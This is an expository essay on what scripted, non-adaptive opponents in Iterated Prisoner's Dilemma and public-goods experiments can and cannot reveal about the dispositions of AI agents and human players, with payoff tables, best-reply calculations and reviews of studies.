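# What scripted, non-adaptive counterparts can and cannot reveal about an AI agent's dispositions

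## What is a scripted counterpart, and what is a disposition?

Researchers who want to know how an AI agent treats others often pair it with a *scripted* counterpart, which follows a rule they chose before the test and that nothing the agent does will change. The counterpart may be a small program that plays a game, or a fixed list of prompts that stands in for a user or an attacker.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) reports a typical test of this kind. Three language models played 100-round games, in which each side could cooperate or defect in every round, against programs that cooperated with a set probability. Against programs that cooperated in more than about 70% of rounds, Llama2 and GPT3.5 seldom retaliated for defections, and the paper describes these two models as "forgiving".

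In ordinary speech, calling a friend "forgiving" means predicting that they will probably put up with future lapses, including other people's. But Llama2's partner was a program that chose each move at random, with odds that would have been the same had Llama2 retaliated every time, so there were no lapses to forgive. It is therefore unclear what calling Llama2 "forgiving" lets us predict about how it would treat a partner who defects on purpose, sees that nothing happens, and does it again.

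### The game and five scripts

The game is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Within a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these scores in the computer tournaments that drew wide attention to the game in the early 1980s. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used the same scores to test 25 language models.

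Repetition lets each player reward or punish the other, which can make cooperation worthwhile. But if both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both should defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they should defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Some testers avoid it by ending the game at random. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used one version of the game with exactly 50 rounds and another with a 5% chance of stopping after each round, which gives 20 rounds on average.

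The table gives the rules for five scripts that recur in this research, with the 70% program added for comparison. The third column uses a notation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which four numbers give the script's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The script's own move comes first in each pair of letters, so CD means the script cooperated and the agent defected. The last two columns show what an agent would earn over 100 rounds by always cooperating or always defecting.

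| Script | Rule | Chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 300 | 500 |
| Always Defect | Defects in every round | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Opens with cooperation, then copies the agent's previous move | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 300 | 104 |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for good | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 300 | 104 |
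| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Opens with cooperation, repeats its move if it earned 5 or 3, changes it if it earned 1 or 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 70% program | Cooperates at random in 70% of rounds | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 210 on average | 380 on average |

Against the 70% program, cooperating earns 2.1 points a round on average (0.7 × 3) and defecting earns 3.8 (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1). A model that forgives this program therefore gives away 1.7 points every time, and its kindness cannot buy anything, since the program's next move does not depend on it. Against Tit-for-Tat a steady habit of cooperating earns almost three times as much as a steady habit of defecting. So "forgiving" may name an expensive mistake in one pairing and good sense in another. (Win-Stay Lose-Shift is an oddity with these payoffs. A constant defector collects 5 and 1 in turn, which averages out at exactly the 3 points of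 mutual cooperation.)

### Four kinds of counterpart

A *fixed-probability counterpart* chooses each action with a set probability, regardless of what the agent does. Examples are the 70% program, Always Cooperate (100% chance of cooperating) and Always Defect (0%). A *reactive script* also follows a fixed rule, but its actions depend on the agent's past moves, as in Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Das and Dube (2026) divide their scripted opponents the same way in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, calling the two groups "stateless" and "reactive".

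An *adaptive counterpart* changes its rule in response to the agent's behavior. A *strategic counterpart* also reasons about the agent and about its own effect on the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how a player might do this in a game of known length, where backward induction recommends constant defection. The player deliberately makes an "irrational" cooperative move so that the other player begins to doubt the usual reasoning and finds it worthwhile to cooperate. No script in the table can choose a move for its effect on the other player's beliefs.

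Responding and learning are separate properties, though people often confuse them. Tit-for-Tat responds to everything the agent does but never learns. If the agent defects in round 3, Tit-for-Tat defects in round 4. If the agent cooperates for ninety rounds and then defects, Tit-for-Tat still defects in the next round, because the earlier cooperation has not changed its rule. A counterpart can also learn between sessions without responding within them. For example, an attacker might send a chatbot a fixed list of prompts whatever it answers, study the results overnight, and write a better list for the next day.

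The border between reactive and adaptive is not sharp, since even a learning algorithm is a program that somebody wrote beforehand. Adaptive Pavlov, which won a 2005 rerun of Axelrod's tournament, plays Tit-for-Tat for six rounds, uses the replies to sort its opponent into one of five categories, and then plays what its designer judged to be the best strategy against that category. Its code never changes. Its treatment of the agent does, though, according to what it has worked out about the agent, and for a tester this second fact matters more, so it belongs with the adaptive counterparts. (Theorists of online learning, the study of decisions made round by round, draw their line elsewhere: their "oblivious" adversary ignores the player's moves and their "adaptive" one may react to them, which puts even Tit-for-Tat on the adaptive side.)

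### Disposition, average score and capability

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions when it would do it if those conditions held. The object's past behavior is at most evidence of the disposition. The entry also separates everyday words like "fragile", which leave the conditions unstated, from explicit descriptions like "breaks when struck".

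Testers define the everyday word "forgiving" in conflicting ways. Affonso measures forgiveness as the probability that a model cooperates in the round right after a defection. Fontana and colleagues look at whether a player goes back to cooperating once the opponent has done so. Tit-for-Tat never cooperates right after a defection, so it would score zero on Affonso's measure, but Fontana and colleagues give it as an example of a forgiving strategy. Two papers on how forgiving language models are may therefore be measuring different things.

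In a repeated game, an agent's disposition is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every combination of a history it could meet and a belief it could hold about its counterpart. A *conditional response* is one part of this rule, the probability of an action after a given recent history. The rule also covers histories that may never occur. Suppose one player intends to defect in every round unless the other side cooperates in the fifteenth, and another intends to defect no matter what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these two players make identical moves against Always Defect. No number of rounds against that counterpart would reveal that their dispositions differ.

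The definition should mention beliefs because the history alone does not determine them. An agent also forms beliefs from other things, such as what the instructions tell it about its opponent, and one history can support several beliefs. Das and Dube had a small reasoning model play 30-round games against five scripts, showing it only the ten most recent rounds. After each sentence of its written reasoning, they used multiple-choice questions to identify who it thought its opponent was and what it was about to do. Its belief tended to change before its action did. In some games against Tit-for-Tat, the model recognised the script and tended to cooperate. In others, as mutual defections filled the log, it increasingly mistook the script for Always Defect and kept defecting. Ten rounds of mutual defection fit both scripts, so the mistake was not simply carelessness. Yet in 94.6% of the Tit-for-Tat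 rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in the same stretch of reasoning and then dropped it, even though the history had not changed.

A test can also change the disposition it was meant to reveal. A standard example in philosophy is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find it live. A test may similarly change an agent that learns as it goes. After 100 rounds with a random program, the agent may have learned to ignore defections, and a tester who looks only at the later rounds could mistake this habit for one the agent had before the test.

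An average score is a different thing from a disposition, because it mixes the agent's rule with the counterpart's behaviour. Suppose an agent looks only at the previous round, and cooperates with probability *a* if the counterpart cooperated there and with probability *b* if it defected. Against a counterpart that cooperates in a share *f* of rounds, the agent's average rate of cooperation is

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

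Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. If its choice depended only on the opponent's previous move, the same model, unchanged, would cooperate in about 66% of rounds with the program that cooperates 70% of the time and in about 31% with a program that cooperates 30% of the time. These rates are only illustrative because Affonso's figures pool several games and many opponents.

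The choice of opponents may also have affected Affonso's averages. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, which he interprets as a sign that cooperation increases with a model's capacity. But the Haiku models played against both scripts and other language models, while the larger ones played only against scripts. At least one of the two Haiku models cooperated more than 60% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the opponents. GPT-5 Nano, which had the lowest average, cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1.0% after its opponent defected, so no mix of opponents could have raised its average much. Averages can also leave out differences between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time overall but never in the tenth and last round.

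*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes most measures of what AI systems tend to do as "mere aggregates of a bias or tendency", and proposes a statistical model that would measure tendencies the way psychometric models already measure abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Affonso's models had fairly similar scores on games that require coordination or strategic reasoning, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so a model that almost never cooperated was presumably still able to.

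However, a lack of capability can easily look like a disposition. When Fontana and colleagues gave Llama2 the complete log of a game against Always Defect, it defected for a while, then gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Much of the apparent forgiveness in the first case may have been trouble with reading a long prompt.

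### Why testers use scripts

A script costs next to nothing to run, while a game between two language models means paying for both. Affonso spent 1,950 US dollars on 51,906 trials, at prices from half a cent per trial for the cheapest models to about 15 cents for Claude Opus 4.6. To save money, he ran the nine most advanced models against scripts only, with one trial for each combination of game and script.

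Scripted counterparts are also repeatable. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one match shows little. With a script, a tester can run the same match a hundred times and report how much the model's behaviour varies. Other people can run the match again years later with newer models. A human partner or a commercial chatbot changes over time, so a match against one can't be repeated in this way.

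The scientific reason for using a scripted opponent is control. If two models each play a learning opponent, the opponent may change differently in each match, and the tester cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models. Affonso gives this as a purpose of his scripts and writes that their behaviour is identical across models. Always Defect does make the same moves against every model, but Tit-for-Tat only follows the same rule. A model that keeps defecting will face a long run of defections and a model that always cooperates will face none, so the two are tested under different conditions that each partly created by its own moves.

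Such control has a drawback, because few of the counterparts that an agent meets outside the laboratory are scripts. Customers, rival negotiators, attackers and other AI agents can all change what they do once they see how the agent behaves. A script can reveal a great deal about how the agent will behave towards them if the agent follows a fixed rule and the script takes it through the histories that matter. The prediction may fail if the script never produced some important history, if the agent held a different belief about whom it was facing, if the agent or its counterpart learned, or if someone looked for the agent's weak points, which a script does not do.

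## What does a known script make measurable?

When a counterpart follows a script, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem, and the tester can work out the *best reply*, the behavior that earns the most points against that script. The tester can then count how often the agent departs from the best reply and how many points it loses each time. Against a thinking player, the best move in a repeated game depends on what that player will do, which depends in turn on what they expect the agent to do. Nobody can make the same count for a game between two people, because nobody knows what one person would have done if the other had acted differently.

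### A program that ignores the agent

The calculation for the 70% program applies to any program that cooperates with a fixed probability *p*. With Axelrod's scores, cooperating earns an average of 3*p* points a round, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, which is at least one point a round.

An agent might still cooperate because it cares how many points the counterpart gets, because it wrongly believes the program will repay cooperation later, or because it has misread the payoffs. All three can produce the same rate of cooperation, so we cannot identify the reason from the rate alone.

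Varying *p* helps a little. Suppose an agent values each of the counterpart's points at a fraction *w* of one of its own. By cooperating instead of defecting, it gives the counterpart 3 extra points if the counterpart cooperates and 4 if the counterpart defects, or 4 − *p* on average. It should cooperate when *w*(4 − *p*) is greater than 1 + *p*, the average number of points it gives up. If *w* is one half, that happens only when *p* is below two thirds. Such an agent would cooperate with programs that cooperate less often and defect against those that cooperate more often. In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama2 and GPT3.5 were tolerant of the programs that cooperated more often. That counts against a fixed concern for the other player's points, but it still fits a habit of returning kindness, a belief that the program responds, or confusion.

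### A program that copies

In a game where cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3, a script could copy the agent's last move with probability *q* and otherwise do the opposite. The script then cooperates in the next round with probability *q* if the agent cooperates and 1 − *q* if the agent defects. Cooperating therefore raises that probability by 2*q* − 1, which adds 3(2*q* − 1) points to the agent's expected score, but it also loses the agent 1 point. If later points count as much as present ones, the agent does better by cooperating when 3(2*q* − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when *q* is above 2/3. To maximize its expected score, the agent should always defect against a script that copies 65% of the time and always cooperate against one that copies 70% of the time (except in the last round, if the agent knows which one that is).

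Pool and Grofman give a general formula for this threshold in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. It applies only if a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects. With Axelrod's scores, the gain is 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the formula doesn't apply. Under those scores, constant defection is best when *q* is below 2/3, constant cooperation is best when it is above 4/5, and alternating between cooperation and defection is best in between. At *q* = 0.75, alternating earns 2.375 points a round, against 2.25 for constant cooperation and 2 for constant defection. A tester who hadn't done this calculation might well describe an alternating agent as erratic, even though it was using the best strategy.

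Calculating the best reply is harder when an agent may meet any of several scripts and needs one strategy that does well against all of them. *Understanding responses to environments for the Prisoners Dilemma*, a thesis from Cardiff University, uses mathematical modelling to explore best replies to collections of scripts whose moves depend only on the previous round.

People notice whether a counterpart responds to them. Downing and Ritter (1976), in *Effects of Contingencies on Cooperative Responding in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared two groups of players. In one group, the opponent always matched the player's previous move. The other group were "yoked" controls, who each received a series of moves that someone else's play had produced, so the moves were the same but did not depend on the control's own choices. Cooperation rose over time among the players with the matching opponent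 and fell among the controls.

Pool and Grofman tested a finer distinction by having 41 West Germans aged 15 to 21 play three 100-round games each against a computer, for small amounts of money. With their payoffs, constant cooperation was the best reply if the computer copied the player's last move more than 11/16 of the time (about 69%), and constant defection was the best reply if it copied less often. In some games the computer copied 62.5% of the time, and in others 87.5%. Leaving out the first and last rounds, players cooperated 30.3% of the time with the first program and 48.5% with the second, and all but six cooperated more with the second. They adjusted in the right direction, but still defected in more than half of the rounds in which cooperation was the better choice.

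Before some games, players also got a tip from "a spy in the computer room" that the computer was sticking to one strategy and that its moves might depend on theirs. The program was the same with or without the tip, but with it, cooperation rose from 42.8% to 55.3% where cooperating increased a player's score and from 25.2% to 36.5% where it did not. Some of what looks like a cooperative disposition in such a test may therefore be a belief that the counterpart responds to the player's moves, and this belief can lower the player's score even when it is true.

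### Grim Trigger with the rule on the screen

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) told participants that they were playing against a computer using Grim Trigger, a script that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before playing, and in every round the screen showed them what the computer was about to do. Each player earned 75 points for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 15. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game continued. Participants knew the probability of continuing, δ (delta), which stayed the same throughout a game.

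A player who always cooperates can expect 75 points per round, for a total of 75/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 120 in the first round and 30 in each later one, for a total of 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating yields more when δ is above 0.5. This is because defecting gains 45 points once and loses 45 in every later round, so it yields more only if the player expects fewer than one further round, and the expected number of further rounds is exactly one when δ is 0.5. Axelrod's scores give the same threshold because the gain and the loss are both 2 points.

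Two more predictions follow. As long as the player has cooperated, every round presents the same choice with the same odds, so a player who was right to cooperate in round 1 should never switch to defection later. Once the player has defected, cooperating earns 15 points instead of 30 and does not affect later rounds, so it is a mistake whatever δ is.

The same game between two people is much harder to analyze. When δ is high enough, it has infinitely many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other, and these always include permanent defection by both players. The players also don't know each other's strategy. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to be using Grim Trigger or Always Defect should cooperate only when δ is above about 0.57. People may also cooperate because they care about what the other person earns. Duffy and colleagues meant their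 design to remove all three complications. The player knows the opponent's strategy, has one best reply to it, and isn't playing against a person.

The experiment had three groups, each of which played 24 games. The first two groups mostly played games with a low δ, so constant defection was the best reply in 16 of the 24. The third group mostly played games with a high δ, so constant cooperation was the best reply in 16.

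| Group | People | Choices per person | Made the best choice every time | Cooperated after their own defection at least once | Cooperated, then defected for the rest of a game, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, supervised by video call | 100 | 48 | 2% | 52% | 78% |
| Online workers in the United States | 149 | 48 | 1% | 54% | 69% |
| Students in a laboratory, longer games | 101 | 99 | 3% | 60% | 75% |

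(The paper's introduction gives 40% in place of the 60%, but its results section shows that about 40% is the share who never made this mistake.)

Allowing for a few mistakes makes little difference, since only 5%, 3% and 8% of people in the three groups chose correctly at least about 94% of the time. Still, people clearly paid some attention to the odds. In the first group, cooperation in the opening round rose from about 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, though the rise was gradual and the theory predicts a jump at 0.5. When δ was 0.4, more than half of the people in each of the first two groups mistakenly cooperated in the opening round.

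Cooperating after one's own defection is the clearest mistake, because neither a taste for risk nor hope about the length of the game can justify it. A person might do it once by pressing the wrong button or to check that the computer behaved as described, but between a quarter and a third of each group did it in three or more of the 13 games that lasted beyond one round. Duffy and colleagues could identify this mistake only because they had chosen Grim Trigger, which never cooperates again once the other player defects. Against Tit-for-Tat, returning to cooperation after a defection can be a sensible way to restore mutual cooperation.

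The last column of the table shows how common it was to cooperate at first and then defect for good. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and interpret much of it as an attempt to guess the final round and earn 120 points in it. In one game with a δ of 0.85, where games last 6.7 rounds on average, a student cooperated for five rounds and then switched to defection. The game lasted 15 rounds, so the student gained 45 points in round 6 and lost 45 in each of the next nine. End-timing became more common as people gained experience, and sometimes they were lucky. In the first group, 17 of the 100 students earned at least as much as the best reply would have, even though they didn't follow it throughout. Judged only by their earnings, these students would have seemed to play perfectly. Because Duffy and colleagues knew the script, they could assess the students' decisions separately from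 their luck.

To explain the mistakes, Duffy and colleagues propose that people combine a rough calculation of what cooperation is worth in the game with a default from everyday life. The weight on the calculation is σ²/(σ² + σᵢ²), where σ² measures how unsure a person is of the default and σᵢ² how noisy that person's calculation is. People who calculate badly should therefore rely more on the default. In the first two groups, people with low scores on a test of careful reasoning cooperated more if they described themselves as patient (the link was weaker among the online workers), while patience made no clear difference among high scorers. If this is right, a score against a known script mixes people's general inclinations with how well they understood the particular game, which a tester would like to measure separately.

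Duffy and colleagues find it hard to imagine that people would make fewer mistakes against human opponents, where there is more to think about. That seems plausible, but the cooperation rates measured against a script do not carry over to human opponents. Using earlier experiments in which people played each other, Duffy and colleagues estimate that cooperation among beginners would rise only from 45.5% to 56% as δ goes from 0.1 to 0.7. After 25 games, it would rise from 16.1% to 62.7% over the same range of δ. The first group's 10% would therefore be far too low as a prediction of how often beginners cooperate with each other in very short games.

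### Scripts that only the experimenter knew

Programmed opponents were common in psychology long before this. Oskamp's *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1971) reviewed them in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. But experimenters often didn't tell subjects the script. Roth and Murnighan (1978) told 121 people that they were facing a programmed opponent, but not what the program was. The opponent was in fact an experimenter who played Tit-for-Tat. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) reports that 19% of these subjects cooperated in the first round when the probability of continuing was 0.105, about 30% when it was 0.5 and 36% when it was 0.895.

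In *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Murnighan and Roth (1983) described a larger experiment with 252 people and twelve sets of payoffs. They told participants that their opponents were other individuals, but an experimenter again played a fixed strategy, either Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger. This time, as the probability of continuing increased, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 37%, then fell to 29%.

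These low rates do not show that people were making mistakes. The experimenters could calculate the best reply because they knew what the opponent would do. A player in the first round didn't know, and one who suspected a constant defector had a good reason to defect. Before calling a departure from the best reply an error, a tester has to make sure that the player knows the rule or has had a fair chance to work it out. The same applies to a language model playing an unnamed program. Cooperating for the first few rounds to see whether the program responds is reasonable exploration, but continuing to cooperate is harder to defend after fifty rounds in which the program has plainly not responded.

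The player must also be trying to earn points. Dal Bó objects that in both of these older experiments the money people took home was not proportional to their points, so they were competing for shares of a fixed sum. Helping the other player therefore reduced their own share, but the best reply was calculated as if they wanted to maximize points. People may also give up points to punish a program that extorts them. A language model usually receives nothing for its points, so a tester who counts its mistakes assumes that it has adopted the goal stated in its prompt.

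### Kindness or confusion

Economists have used computer partners to measure how much of people's apparent generosity is really misunderstanding. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used a public goods game, a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Four players each get 50 tokens per round for ten rounds. A token is worth one cent to a player who keeps it, or half a cent to each of the four players if it goes into a common pot. Each contributed token therefore costs the giver half a cent and earns the group two cents.

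Twenty students played this game with each other, and another 32 each knowingly played with three computers. Houser and Kurzban fixed the computers' contributions beforehand, told the students so, and announced the computers' total before each decision. A student's contribution could not influence the computers or benefit another player, so Houser and Kurzban attribute all contributions in this second version to confusion. Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. The second figure is 54% of the first, so Houser and Kurzban attribute 54% of the contributions among people to confusion.

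The economist James Andreoni had reached a similar figure of about half in 1995, with a different method. He paid people from a fixed pool of money, with more going to those who contributed less than the others, so contributing could not benefit the group as a whole.

The division assumes that people are equally confused in both versions, but the results over time cast doubt on this. Contributions to the computers' pot fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while contributions among people fell only from 62% to 51%. If confusion was the same in both versions, the part due to kindness must have grown from 16 percentage points to 37 over ten rounds. That is possible, since people who come to understand the game may give on purpose what they had first given by accident. But playing with computers may also have made the incentives easier to see, so that confusion faded faster in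 that version. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that their computer version may be the less confusing one, which would make the 54% estimate too low. It would be too high if some students gave to the computers' pot because they wanted to be generous to the experimenter, wanted to avoid looking greedy, or didn't believe the instructions.

To study the decline in contributions, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, withheld the information people needed to understand the game, so they could learn only from their results. This learning accounted for at least 41% of the change over time in the ordinary game. Houser and Kurzban had concluded that falling confusion could account for all of it. The two results are compatible, but they leave a wide range, from 41% to 100%.

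In public goods games, many people give more when others give more, and researchers have often taken them to be fair-minded "conditional cooperators". *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew et al., 2016) found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers. Fairness towards other players does not easily explain why someone would match a computer's contributions. The test had correctly measured a conditional response, but researchers were wrong to infer a motive from it.

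*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* sets out an objection to all these experiments: a game with computerized partners may not be the same game, or people may decide differently in it. People who match a computer's contributions might be applying a habit they formed with other people, whose contributions they matched out of fairness. The computer version would then show that the habit persists when fairness is no longer a reason to match, but it wouldn't rule out fairness as the original reason.

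## Which different dispositions look alike against a script?

The people who matched a computer's contributions had at least shown a conditional response, and the dispute was about their motive. Many tests do not establish even a conditional response, because several different rules would have produced the same record. Economists call such rules *observationally equivalent*. Whether two rules are equivalent in a given test depends on the script and on whether the tester keeps the whole record or only an average.

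### Three agents with the same average

Suppose a tester runs three agents against a program that flips a coin each round. One agent plays Tit-for-Tat, one plays Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and one flips its own coin. The table gives each agent's cooperation rate over 100 rounds against three counterparts. In the last column, the agent's move comes first in each pair of letters.

| Agent | Against a coin-flip program | Against Always Defect | Against a copy of itself | Chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD |
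|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | about 50% | 1% | 100% | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | about 50% | 50% | 100% | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Coin-flipper | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Tit-for-Tat copies the coin's previous move, so it cooperates half the time. Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, which against a coin also happens half the time. The three averages of 50% don't show that Tit-for-Tat would almost never cooperate with a constant defector, or that Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift would each cooperate in every round with a copy of itself.

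The record of the same coin-flip games does separate them. In 100 rounds, each of the four outcomes comes up about 25 times, and the tester can count how often the agent cooperated after each. Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift make opposite moves after every round in which they defected. The chance that the coin-flipper passes for Tit-for-Tat by luck is below 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds. So the coin-flip program was a good test, but the tester lost the information by averaging.

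### When scripted play is enough

A counterpart in these games can influence the agent only through its moves. If the agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the moves so far, it responds to a given history the same way whether a cunning opponent or a series of coin flips produced it. A script that produces every relevant history often enough therefore lets the tester predict the agent's behavior against any counterpart, including one that learns or plans. For an agent that looks only at the previous round, five numbers are enough: its chance of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes.

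The opening round is easy to neglect because it occurs only once per game. A version of Tit-for-Tat that opens with defection has the same four conditional responses as the ordinary version, and the same average in a long game against an opponent that chooses by coin flip. But when each version plays a copy of itself, the ordinary one always cooperates and the one that opens with defection never does.

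Observing each history often enough can also take many rounds. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) gives a 20-round example with Extort-2, a strategy that tries to secure the larger share of the points. Its true probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. Against a program that alternated between cooperation and defection, the observed frequencies were 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4. A tester who treated these frequencies as the true probabilities would conclude that Extort-2 never breaks off mutual cooperation, and would predict that against Always Cooperate it soon settles into cooperating in every round. It would actually keep defecting in a quarter of the rounds. The error comes from the estimate for CC, which occurred only twice. For the paper's main results, each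 match ran for 2,000 rounds and was repeated 60 times.

Longer memories are a bigger obstacle. The last round has 4 possible outcomes, the last three rounds have 64 possible records, and the last ten have 1,048,576. Fontana and colleagues showed their language models the last ten rounds and played 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting of the random program. Those 10,000 rounds could have covered at most 1% of the histories that a model might have treated differently. To predict how the model would respond to the rest, a tester has to assume that it responds similarly to similar histories. That assumption is plausible, but the games don't establish it.

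The assumption of a one-round memory can at least be checked by playing the agent against several scripts. If the assumption holds, the agent's four conditional responses should be the same against each script, apart from chance. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies, and the top scorers failed this check. Judged by their conditional responses, they extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, which no strategy with a one-round memory can do. Measuring the four responses against a single opponent would therefore have given a wrong description of these strategies.

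### Reusing recorded games

A tester can predict an agent's play against a new counterpart without assuming anything about the agent's memory. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, call this method *off-policy evaluation*. It uses data collected under one rule to estimate what would happen under another. Here, the agent stays the same and the counterpart's rule changes. The tester weights each recorded game by the probability that the new counterpart would have made the old counterpart's moves, given what the agent did, divided by the probability that the old counterpart would have made them. The tester then takes a weighted average over the games.

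Suppose the records come from a coin-flip program and the tester wants to know whether the agent would cooperate in round 11 against Always Defect. Only games in which the coin came up "defect" ten times in a row can help. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so 10,000 games would contain about ten usable ones. For round 101, the coin would have to come up "defect" 100 times in a row. The chance of that is about 8 in 10³¹, and no feasible number of games would contain one. The same odds apply to Tit-for-Tat or any other counterpart without randomness, because the coin flips would have to match the one series of moves it would have made in reply to the agent's.

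The method works better when the new counterpart resembles the old one, but even a modest difference can greatly reduce the useful data over many rounds. To use coin-flip games to predict play against a program that cooperates 60% of the time, the tester multiplies a game's weight by 1.2 each time the coin-flip counterpart cooperates and by 0.8 each time it defects. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of games by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. For the 60% program, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per round, reaching about 50 after 100 rounds, so 10,000 coin-flip games are worth about 200 games against that program. For a 70% program, it grows by a factor of 1.16 per round and reaches about 2.8 million, so the same 10,000 games are worth less than one.

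A tester who assumes that the agent has a short memory can predict long games from modest data, because every round in which a history recurs gives fresh evidence of how the agent responds to it. Without that assumption, the tester can predict only short games or games against counterparts much like the original script. Neither method can predict how the agent would respond to a history that the script can never produce.

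### Agents that never defect first

Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift all open with cooperation and never defect unless the other player has defected. Against a program that always cooperates, all four cooperate in every round, so more rounds would not tell them apart. The same is true of any agent that never defects first, however harshly it would retaliate against a defection.

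Knight and colleagues note that two of Extort-2's four conditional responses cannot be measured against Always Cooperate. (They name the two that follow Extort-2's own defections, but the ordering in their example shows it must be the two that follow the opponent's defections.) They suggest filling such gaps with a reasonable guess, and in their calculations they use the player's overall cooperation rate. Tit-for-Tat's rate against Always Cooperate is 100%, so its filled-in description would be 1, 1, 1, 1, the same as Always Cooperate's.

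They also suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment, where moves sometimes go wrong. A tester who controls the script can do the same thing more easily by planning a few defections. In the table, a nine-round script defects in rounds 3 and 6 whatever the agent does.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | C |
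| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim Trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | C |

After the first defection, Always Cooperate keeps cooperating, Tit-for-Tat retaliates once, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Grim Trigger keep defecting. The second defection separates the last two, because only Win-Stay Lose-Shift returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. A language model whose answers vary between runs would need many repetitions, but we can learn more about these four strategies from nine rounds like these than from any amount of play against Always Cooperate.

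Players face the same problem as testers. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that someone who plays Tit-for-Tat cannot tell whether a cooperative opponent is using Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger, and they suggest that people may randomize some of their own play to find out. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants studied records of games and modelled the strategies behind them. When a record fitted several strategies equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes.

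### Rules with hidden states

The strategies so far are simple finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states. Its state determines its output, and each input may move it to another state. Tit-for-Tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the counterpart's last move determines which it is in. An agent with more states can keep track of more, such as how many times the counterpart has defected.

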